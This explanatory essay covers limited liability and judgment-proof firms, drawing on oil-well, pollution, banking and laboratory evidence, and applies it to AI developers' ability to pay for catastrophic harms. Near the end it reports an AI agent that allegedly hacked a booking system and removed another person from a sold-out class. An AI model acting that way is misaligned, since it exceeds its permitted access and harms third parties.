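Small oil companies in Texas used to be able to avoid cleaning up their wells easily, by going out of business. A well that has stopped producing needs a cement plug, or it may leak into the groundwater. If its owner no longer exists, it becomes an orphan well, and the state has to pay for the plug. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed on oil and gas companies in 2001 and 2002, mostly because the companies had closed and had no assets.

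In June 2001 the legislature passed an insurance mandate, which took effect in March 2002. It required every producer to have a bond, usually an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, for damage that a defunct producer leaves behind. Since 1991, producers with clean records had been able to pay a $100 annual fee instead, and most did. A producer with up to ten wells could comply with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but sometimes more than 10% if a producer had weak finances or a poor safety record. The bond cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%, which was a lot for the smallest fifth of producers, whose annual revenue was below about $27,000.

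Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the mandate's effects using the way Texas introduced it. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended on when it had first filed its paperwork. Similar firms therefore came under the mandate in different months, more or less by chance. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, gives the percentage of producers that left the industry each year. Years run from March to February.

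| Producers by size | 2001 | 2002 (mandate begins) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, the mandate drove out an extra 5% to 7% of producers, nearly all of them small. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives 7.5%. Some of these firms might have left soon anyway, since fewer than usual left the following year. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut production by about 5%.

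Pollution fell too. Firms leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, and the number fell to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by about two-thirds relative to the number of active rigs. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations by large producers hardly changed, as one would expect if they could already pay for the damage they caused.

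The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on exits. Accidents are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and other changes in Texas around 2001 could have contributed to the improvement. Boomhower found no other new regulation that seemed likely to explain it. Comparing Texas with Louisiana reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to about half, which is still large.

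The firms that left in 2002 had worse records than those that stayed, which weakens another possible objection, made in local newspapers, that insurers drove out good small firms along with bad ones. According to the 2015 version of the study, the firms that left had committed 42% more violations per well and were more than twice as likely to own wells that would cost over two years' revenue to plug. Other operators took over about 88% of their leases, so most of the oil remained in production under owners with better records.

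The 2015 version also helps to distinguish taking too little care from choosing the wrong projects. Among firms that stayed in business throughout, violations per well fell by about 16% (19% for the whole industry) and blowouts fell by 62% (67% for the whole industry). The estimates for violations are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from greater care and the rest from bad operators leaving.

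Plugging a well has a predictable cost, so an owner who plans to dissolve the company and leave that bill to someone else is not gambling in the usual sense. Much of the behaviour that changed was like this. The blowouts are better evidence about risk, since they are accidents that an owner would rather avoid.

### Passing the hazard to a smaller company

If small companies can escape liability, large ones have a reason to let them do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in industries whose workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard, by which time a small employer may have closed. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Their book chapter of the same title links the entry of small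 firms into risky industries to a change in liability rules in the early 1970s.

The main weakness of their study is that it compares industries, and hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) instead compares American states as they adopted strict liability for toxic pollution. Alberini and Austin allowed for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt strict liability, and found that it made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, except among the smallest firms. They think small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but they found no clear increase in the number of small firms.

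Oil wells provide a more direct record, because state agencies track who owns each one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of well sales between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells are especially likely to go to low-value firms. After a sale they produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that the difference is five percentage points, and that the four states in the study require too little financial security to make many owners plug their wells.

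Sellers choose which wells to sell, so the sale itself may not cause a well to go unplugged. Small buyers might also operate old wells at lower cost, though that would better explain why they buy the wells than why they don't plug them.

A company can also be large and still be unable to pay. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes Diversified Energy, which owned about 68,000 wells, more than the next five American producers combined. The Ford School estimates that plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000. Even at $22,000 each, plugging them all would cost about $1.5 billion, more than the company's stock market value of $1.14 billion. The costs would fall due over many years, so this doesn't make the company insolvent today. But regulators hesitate to enforce the rules against a firm in this position, because if they push it into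 liquidation, taxpayers may become responsible for the wells. The company's inability to pay therefore weakens regulation as well as liability.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

Large corporations can cap their losses by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary, a separate company that they own. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a Supreme Court decision that strengthened this protection. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst ones. Before 1998, courts in some parts of the country made the parent company pay if its subsidiary was insolvent and the parent had controlled it or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as the site's operator only if it had run the polluting facility directly.

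The ruling changed little in regions whose courts already took the narrower view. Akey and Appel therefore compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the decision, including plants that had the same parent company or emitted the same chemicals. Plants whose parent companies gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% over the next five years, relative to the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%.

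Akey and Appel found no change in the plants' output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. They did find a drop of 15% to 17% in changes to equipment and production processes that would reduce pollution. The companies thus appear to have spent less on care, as Shavell's model predicts. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, whose parents were most likely to need the protection. Plants with no parent company, which gained nothing from the ruling, showed no increase.

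Investors seem to have recognised the benefit. Around the oral arguments in the case, shares in the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 1% more than those of other parents. They did not rise further when the court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already inferred the result from the justices' questions.

The exact percentages are uncertain because most plants seem to have released none of a given chemical into the ground, and estimates of percentage changes depend on how researchers treat zeros. There are also only about a dozen federal court regions, so an unrelated event in a few of them could distort the estimate, although dropping any one region didn't change the result. These weaknesses affect the size of the estimate more than its direction.

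The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes a different study of chemical companies, in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This is much weaker evidence that liability matters than the *Bestfoods* study, because companies with dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons. In the *Bestfoods* study, the law changed while the plants and their owners stayed the same.

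### Bankers with more or less to lose

Changes to marriage law in nineteenth-century New England created a natural experiment, because two bank presidents in the same town could have different amounts to lose depending on when they had married. Presidents owned many of their banks' shares, which carried double liability, so if a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and then owe up to the same amount again. Under the old law, a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, so the bank's creditors could claim it too. New laws let newly married women keep their property separate, which protected it from those creditors.

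*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks whose presidents married before the new laws with banks whose presidents married after them, using records from 1867 to 1880. The second group borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the presidents whose liability had fallen most.

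Because men who married later might have been different kinds of bankers, Koudijs and colleagues compared bank presidents of the same age who had first married at the same age and lived in the same state. This leaves fewer obvious alternative explanations than most studies of banks do. Their 2019 summary of *For Richer, for Poorer* adds that manufacturers in counties with more cautious bankers were no less likely to adopt steam power, an expensive new technology. Stricter liability therefore doesn't seem to have kept good projects from getting funded, although steam power is only one kind of investment.

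Until the 1930s, most US states imposed double liability on bank shareholders, but some used ordinary limited liability, also called single liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with single liability had a 29% higher rate of distress. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, which at the time was often a way of dealing with a failing bank.

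Double liability is a good test of incentives because shareholders pay the extra money only after the bank has failed. A bank required to hold more capital may fail less often simply because it has a larger cushion against losses. Double liability provides no such cushion, so any fall in the failure rate must come from the behaviour of the bank or its depositors.

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared banks in New York, where all the banks they studied had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where some had single liability. Before the Depression, single- and double-liability banks did not differ significantly in cash or capital as a share of assets. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months than double-liability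 banks did. Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability reassured depositors, who then watched their banks less closely, and that this may have cancelled out the shareholders' extra caution.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in borrowing or cash before the Depression. They suspect that the single-liability banks had made riskier loans, which would not have appeared in these figures, or had started to gamble after their first losses. On this view, depositors withdrew their money from single-liability banks because those banks were in worse shape. Failures are a better measure of hidden risk than cash ratios, so the larger study seems more persuasive. But if nervous depositors caused some of the failures by withdrawing their money, the 29% gap overstates the difference in risk-taking.

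Other research on bank liability is also divided. Aldunate and colleagues cite a study of 84 banks in three states that found banks with limited liability held more volatile assets, and another of about 40 New York banks that found they held less volatile ones. A third study, using state-level data from 1892 to 1930, found that single-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises. The comparison of neighbouring banks isn't conclusive, but it is probably more reliable than these studies because it uses far more banks and matches them more carefully.

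Double liability may have worked mainly through managers. Bankers in the 1920s typically owned large stakes in their banks, so the rule put their own money at risk. Summarizing the study, Aldunate concludes that exposing today's decision-makers to losses would probably make banks safer. Aldunate is less confident that exposing shareholders in general would do so, because they are now more dispersed and less involved in decisions.

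The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is poor evidence of how much a floor on losses changes behaviour, although economists often treat it as the standard example of gambling by insolvent lenders. Interest rates rose and regulation loosened at around the same time, and there was no similar group of thrifts without deposit insurance for comparison. Akerlof and Romer's evidence of looting also suggests that some of the worst lending was not a bet that the loans would pay off.

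### Companies in trouble that played safe

The evidence is mixed on whether companies close to bankruptcy make riskier investments, as they should if owners gamble with other people's money when they have little left to lose. Several studies have found that they don't. Akey and Appel name three of these and list others that did find risk-shifting.

Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, followed 31 companies that had borrowed heavily in buyouts and similar deals and then struggled to repay their debts. They found no sign that the companies turned to riskier investments. The sample is small, and most of the companies were sound businesses with too much debt, so their owners still had something to lose.

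Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied oil and gas companies, which can drill in known fields or in unproven ground, where a well is more likely to be dry. As the companies neared financial distress, they took less of this risk. The reduction was greatest among companies with bank loans, debts due soon, or strict covenants (loan conditions that let the lender intervene if the borrower's finances worsen). This suggests that lenders were restraining them.

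Managers' fear for their own jobs may also explain some of this caution. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies that learned their workers had been exposed to a newly identified carcinogen, and so might face large claims. Companies with weak finances were especially likely to respond by buying unrelated businesses with steady income, which is the reverse of risk-shifting. Share prices tended to fall when companies announced these purchases, so the managers were probably protecting themselves at the shareholders' expense.

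Gilje and Boomhower found opposite behaviour in the same industry, but the losses they studied fell on different people. A dry well wastes money that the company could have used to repay its bank, and the bank can discourage this with a loan covenant. A leaking well mostly harms neighbours and taxpayers, who have no contract with the company and usually don't know they will be harmed until the damage is done.

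Lenders protect accident victims only when doing so also protects their loans. A bank may insist on some precautions because a large accident could bankrupt its borrower. But the bank's loss is capped, like the shareholders', because it can't lose more than it lent. It may even prefer that a struggling company spend its last cash on interest instead of pollution controls. The *Bestfoods* study fits this account, because the increase in pollution was concentrated at plants whose parent companies were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

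The studies of distressed companies are therefore good evidence that owners and managers don't always gamble when they can, but much weaker evidence that companies will be careful with losses that fall on strangers.

### Laboratory games

An experimenter can change who pays for a loss and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible in the field. In *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, 2013), participants chose how much to put into a risky investment. They took more risk when other members of their group had to cover part of their losses. This supports the prediction that people take more risk when their own losses are capped, even if fellow participants have to pay the rest.

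*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014) tested how much care people take rather than how they invest. Participants played firms that could pay to reduce the chance of an accident that would harm a third party. Firms spent more on safety under strict liability or negligence than under no liability, and the two rules worked about equally well. Whether the firm could pay for all the harm made no significant difference.

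This last result is consistent with the judgment-proof theory, which predicted no difference in this game. If a precaution is cheap enough, even a firm that could pay for only part of the damage gains by taking it. The firm with $20 billion in the earlier example would buy a precaution that cost $1 billion and cut its risk of ruin from 10% to 1%, because this would save it $1.8 billion on average. To test whether a floor matters, an experiment needs a precaution that is worth buying for a firm that can pay for all the damage but not for one that can't.

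Many participants paid for safety even when they had no liability, and liability increased their spending less than the theory predicted. People apparently care somewhat about harming others, even strangers in a laboratory. This concern, which the economic models leave out, could restrain managers too. But spending a few dollars to protect others is much easier than spending a few billion, especially if rivals are spending less. Experimenters also can't impose losses large enough to resemble bankruptcy, so these games are better at showing that an effect exists than at measuring it.

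### From oil wells and banks to AI developers

The evidence is most consistent where losses fall on people who have no contract with the company. After the Texas mandate and the *Bestfoods* decision, companies changed their safety spending as the theory predicts. The results for banks mostly fit the theory too, but are more mixed. The clearest conflict is in the results for companies near bankruptcy, and most of it is explained by whether the people at risk could protect themselves. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who could not protect themselves, so studies of pollution are probably a better guide to it than studies of distressed borrowers.

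The Texas results are hard to apply to AI developers because the producers that responded were tiny. Four-fifths of producers earned less than about $1.05 million a year, and the largest fifth hardly reacted. The largest producers could already pay to plug their wells, so the mandate made little difference to what they stood to lose. Their weak reaction therefore doesn't show that a floor has no effect on big companies. A leading AI developer could likewise pay for a $50 million accident, but an accident costing trillions would put it closer to the position of the small producers.

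The *Bestfoods* study is more useful here because it includes large public companies, which responded most strongly. It shows that size and professional management don't stop a company from reacting to a change in its legal exposure. The 5% to 17% increase in pollution was harmful, but modest compared with the reckless bets in the simplest economic models. These companies still faced inspections, fines and other environmental laws, so the study measures the effect of weakening one restraint among several.

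Bankers' own wealth seems to have mattered both in New England and during the Depression. The same may be true at AI companies whose founders own large stakes, since those founders would lose a great deal if the company failed. But their losses would still stop at their personal wealth. The bank studies compare people who had more or less to lose in an ordinary failure, so they don't show how people treat a risk of losses larger than the wealth of anyone involved.

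Anderson and colleagues describe how better-protected depositors stop watching their bank. This effect may be less of a problem for AI. Members of the public who might suffer in a catastrophe have little power to monitor a developer, so promising them compensation would not remove much scrutiny. Trout argues that market forces already give companies reasons to prevent accidents that hurt their customers, but that these forces are much weaker when the victims are outsiders. A good record on everyday product safety is therefore limited evidence that a developer takes enough care against disasters.

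Trout also separates financial distress from being judgment-proof, two problems that the field studies often combine. A company short of cash may cut safety spending because it needs the money this month, even if it would have to pay for an accident in full. An AI developer with plenty of cash could lack this motive and still have too little reason to prevent a trillion-dollar loss. We may therefore learn little about rich companies from the finding that distressed ones pollute more.

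Regulators in Texas could let hundreds of bad operators close because other firms were ready to take over their wells. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI, and a government that depends on them may be as reluctant to push one into bankruptcy as regulators are to bankrupt Diversified Energy. Other developers might take over a closed company's customers, but if they were no better able to pay for a catastrophe, the transfer would not reduce the risk as it did in Texas.

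The size of any effect on AI developers is hard to predict, mainly because there is no record of losses. Oil producers and their insurers had seen many blowouts and could estimate the cost of plugging a well, and chemical companies knew what a toxic site might cost them. They could therefore budget for a change in who pays as a fairly definite sum. An AI developer has no comparable figure for a catastrophe, and its managers may disagree about whether a catastrophe is even possible. If they think the chance is negligible, changing the cap on their losses will barely affect what they do. If they think it is several percent, the effect could be much larger than anything in the Texas or *Bestfoods* data.

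## What AI developers could pay after a catastrophe

An AI developer's owners can lose at most the market value of their shares, which limits their financial reason to prevent a disaster. Victims can collect only what the company holds or can raise by selling or borrowing, which is usually far less than the shares are worth. At the leading developers, both amounts were much larger in late 2026 than a year earlier.

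### What the developers own

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81.3 billion, a record. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the price jumped by 34% when trading opened the next day, and that the company was briefly worth over $2 trillion, a gain on paper of about half a trillion dollars.

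Cash is a better guide to what victims could collect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds from the registration document that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing its notes as its share price rose. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion.

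In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. At that rate it would need almost three years to earn $20 billion and about 135 years to earn $1 trillion. Most of the $1.5 trillion valuation therefore comes from profits that investors expect in the future, which a catastrophe might prevent the company from ever earning.

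Anthropic has also made large commitments to its suppliers of computing power. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $441 billion. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, either side can cancel one of these contracts, under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

If an AI developer went bankrupt, its suppliers could compete with accident victims for the same money. Suppose the developer had $200 billion left, owed victims $1 trillion and owed suppliers $200 billion for broken contracts. If their claims ranked equally, each creditor would get about 17 cents per dollar owed, and the victims would recover about $167 billion.

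OpenAI is still a private company. It raised $122 billion in March, has annualized revenue of about $50 billion and has committed over $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June it had no debt and only $46 million of quarterly capital spending.

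The lack of debt helps victims, because no lender can claim the assets ahead of them. But such low capital spending suggests that other companies own most of the data centres OpenAI uses, so victims couldn't have them sold to pay compensation. Trout observes that AI start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, who can leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. A model that had just caused a catastrophe might also attract few buyers.

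SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026. Trout had judged xAI better able to pay than most start-ups, partly because Musk backed it and his fortune was then about $374 billion. This seems to overlook limited liability, since Musk could choose to rescue the company but ordinarily would not have to. Trout's stronger reason was xAI's supercomputer. If the company owned the machine's 200,000 Nvidia chips, they were worth roughly $4 billion, and a court could order their sale.

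Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta can draw on large profits from other businesses. Trout found in mid-2025 that each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Their market values were in the low trillions, and Meta was still worth slightly more than Anthropic in November 2026. The French developer Mistral is much smaller, with annualized revenue of about $30 million in 2025 and a valuation of around $6 billion.

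### Harms from $1 billion to $5 trillion

The table shows how much of each harm these sums would cover. It leaves out the companies' other obligations and any money they have since spent. The rows based on market value are also optimistic, because they are accurate only if that value survives the accident.

| Developer and measure | Amount | $1bn | $20bn | $1tn | $5tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet or Microsoft, net assets (2025) | hundreds of $bn | all | all | part | under 20% |
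| Meta, market value | over $1.5tn | all | all | all | about 30% |
| Anthropic, market value | $1.5tn | all | all | all | 30% |
| Anthropic, cash before share sale | $131bn | all | all | 13% | 3% |
| OpenAI, valuation | $1.25tn | all | all | all | 25% |
| OpenAI, raised in March and November | $133bn | all | all | 13% | 3% |
| SpaceX, raised in June listing | $85.7bn | all | all | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral, valuation (2025) | $6bn | all | 30% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

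All the large developers could probably pay $20 billion. In 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and OpenAI $300 billion, Trout thought a sudden liability of that size could plausibly bankrupt either of them if investors refused to put in more money. Trout expected the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. Anthropic and OpenAI now seem not to be judgment-proof for a $20 billion loss, though a company like Mistral probably still is.

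Even a company worth more than $1 trillion would find a harm of that size much harder to pay for. To raise the money by selling shares, Anthropic would need a sale about twelve times as large as its record offering, just after a disaster it was responsible for.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If a court valued each life at $5 million, the damages would be $5 trillion. The policy writer Dean Ball's point from the first section still holds at that amount. Ball imagined Anthropic valued at $800 billion. It is now worth nearly twice that, but the damages would still be more than three times its value.

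The earlier model of care roughly shows how much this gap matters. Suppose again that spending x billion dollars on precautions leaves an accident risk of 0.1e^(−x), but that the accident would now cost $5 trillion. The right amount to spend is $6.2 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.02%. Owners with $1.5 trillion to lose would spend $5.0 billion and leave a risk of about 0.07%, so the expected harm would be $3.3 billion instead of $1 billion. A company worth $6 billion would spend nothing, leaving a risk of 10% and an expected harm of $500 billion.

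The risk curve is invented, but the comparison suggests that a floor on losses is a much bigger problem at a small developer than at a giant one, if both can do the same amount of harm. The comparison also assumes that owners know the risk and would lose their whole stake in a catastrophe. They might lose most of it even in a smaller accident, if customers left or regulators withdrew the product.

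### How much insurance would add

Developers carry the same kinds of liability policy as other technology companies. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect these policies to cover most AI mishaps so far, such as chatbots' false statements. Few policies mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity. Trout cites a November 2025 report that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover.

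Most catastrophes already fell outside these policies. Trout considers it nearly certain that the policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which rules out coverage for several of the disasters people fear from AI. The policies also limit the payment for any single error. If a policy has a per-claim limit of $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

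Trout uses the largest existing policies to estimate the most that private insurers could offer. Airlines and nuclear operators buy policies in the low billions of dollars, and some companies combine several, but Trout doubts that anyone has more than $20 billion of cover. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. A single AI accident costing $1 trillion would use up nearly all of it, and the surplus also has to back their home, car and business policies.

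Anthropic has also warned its investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially that of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Developers appear to have bought far less cover than Trout's limit. Insurance Journal (2025), relaying a report in the *Financial Times*, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million. One person familiar with the matter thought the figure was much lower, and all agreed that it fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. Even $300 million would pay for only 1.5% of a $20 billion loss.

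EconoFact attributes insurers' caution partly to a lack of reliable data on large AI losses. Some newer insurers specialise in AI, including Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They may judge the risk better, but they would still need enough capital to pay large claims.

OpenAI has therefore considered insuring itself, either by setting aside some of its investors' money or by creating a "captive", an insurance company that it would own, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Either method could stop the company from spending the money before victims needed it, but neither would bring in money from outside. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The settlement is about 1% of the cash Anthropic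 had a year later, so the company could now easily cover a loss of this size.

### Would the government step in?

Owners may also expect the government to rescue a company that can't pay. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres. Friar soon withdrew the remark, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

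The dispute was about loans for data centres, so it provides little direct evidence about who would pay after an accident. A government could protect a company's lenders, its victims or its shareholders, and each choice affects incentives differently. If it guarantees the loans, lenders have less reason to monitor the company. If it compensates the victims, the company may face less pressure to pay them. Shareholders keep their gains only if the government protects them too, and governments often don't. When the United States rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80%.

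Sacks's argument is persuasive for a single company that runs out of money for ordinary reasons. It is weaker if several developers could fail at once because of a catastrophe or a long fall in AI shares, which had already dropped sharply by November 2026. A government would find it much harder to let the whole industry collapse, and suppliers with hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts at stake would have good reason to lobby for a rescue.

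Developers can't all count on equal treatment from the government. Nolan describes Anthropic's conflict with the US government, which began after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A company in this position has less reason to expect a friendly rescue, and Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks it faces.

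### Does the floor explain what developers do?

Trout examined the AI industry expecting judgment-proofness to be its main problem, as Trout's earlier work had argued, but was surprised to conclude that other pressures matter at least as much. One reason is that Trout does not think Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

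That seems right, but it shows only that a change of this size would matter little to companies that could already raise the money. Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that private insurers could cover. Most of the loss from a $5 trillion disaster would still fall on other people, so we can't use the thought experiment to judge whether the floor matters for losses that large. Trout's and Ball's conclusions are compatible because they concern losses of very different sizes.

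Trout emphasises competitive pressure most. Work on preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers and takes time and money away from the next model. As signs of neglect, Trout points to reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show that more work is needed, but warns that this could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow its progress alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can help build their successors.

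Another possibility is that developers think the danger is small. Trout suspects that founders of young companies are prone to overconfidence, and experts disagree so much about the risk that a developer could honestly believe it is low. In one survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but this doesn't explain why companies give it less priority.

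Optimism of this kind can't easily explain Anthropic's conduct. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone with that view might still build AI because they believe less careful people would otherwise do it first. Limited liability doesn't explain the choice very well either, because Amodei would presumably die with everyone else. A financial floor better explains why a company would risk disasters that would ruin or kill many other people but leave its owners and managers alive and rich.

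Developers also sometimes take more care than the law seems to require. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Weil explains that under negligence law, a developer that runs the standard tests before release is unlikely to be liable if someone gets around the safeguards and misuses the model. If so, Anthropic could perhaps have released the model widely with little legal risk.

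The restricted release is evidence against the idea that developers do only what liability makes profitable. It is weaker evidence that they would be careful about a trillion-dollar harm. A wave of cyberattacks might do a few billion dollars of damage, which Anthropic could pay for, and might drive away customers or provoke new regulation. A company worth $1.5 trillion has financial reasons to avoid these outcomes, whether or not it cares about the victims.

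Anthropic's legal structure might also encourage restraint. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that a trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. In principle, trustees who own no shares have no reason to take a gamble that benefits only shareholders. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards the trust more as a sound governance body than as an AI safety body.

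Shareholders may also discourage developers from taking risks. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats rogue AI systems as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation. However, a share price can reflect only the losses that shareholders themselves expect to bear. About three weeks after Anthropic published its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", investors paid more than the proposed price range for its shares. They may have thought such an outcome unlikely, or ignored the harm it would do to other people.

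### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be how much a developer spends to prevent harms of different sizes. Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident in full, so if it neglected that risk as badly as the risk of a $5 trillion accident, the floor on its losses couldn't be the main reason, and competition or optimism would be more likely. If it took proper care against the $10 billion accident but did hardly more to prevent a $5 trillion accident than a $1.5 trillion one, the floor would be a better explanation. Developers don't publish safety budgets broken down by size of harm, but a regulator or an insurer could ask for them.

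Changes in a developer's behaviour over time could also help identify why it takes risks. A developer that is mainly worried about rivals should become more careful when a rule slows all of them equally, even if its liability stays the same. One that underestimates the danger should become more careful when it sees convincing new evidence of it. A serious accident would be a poor test because it would change beliefs, customers' behaviour and the likely law at once.

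The growth in Anthropic's value offers a partial test of whether owners want more care when they have more to lose. Its owners had about $60 billion to lose in early 2025 and about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so they should now want much more care against disasters that cost between those amounts. But its models also became far more capable over that period, which would justify more safety work regardless of how much the owners had to lose. A fair comparison would need another developer whose models improved as much while its value stayed about the same.

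## Laws that would raise or cap AI developers' liability

A developer's wealth helps victims only if they can win a claim against the developer. In the United States, they would mostly have to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, while the norms for this work are still emerging. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

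Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks AI's opacity is less of an obstacle than it seems. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. Deciding whose fault it was may be harder. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. In a case like this, the user, the model's maker, the company that customized the agent and the cloud provider could each bear some responsibility.

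### OpenAI's lawsuits and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance". The cases may help settle how much care a developer owes its users. But even a $1 billion award would be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's valuation, so the cases will not show how the company would behave if it couldn't pay the damages.

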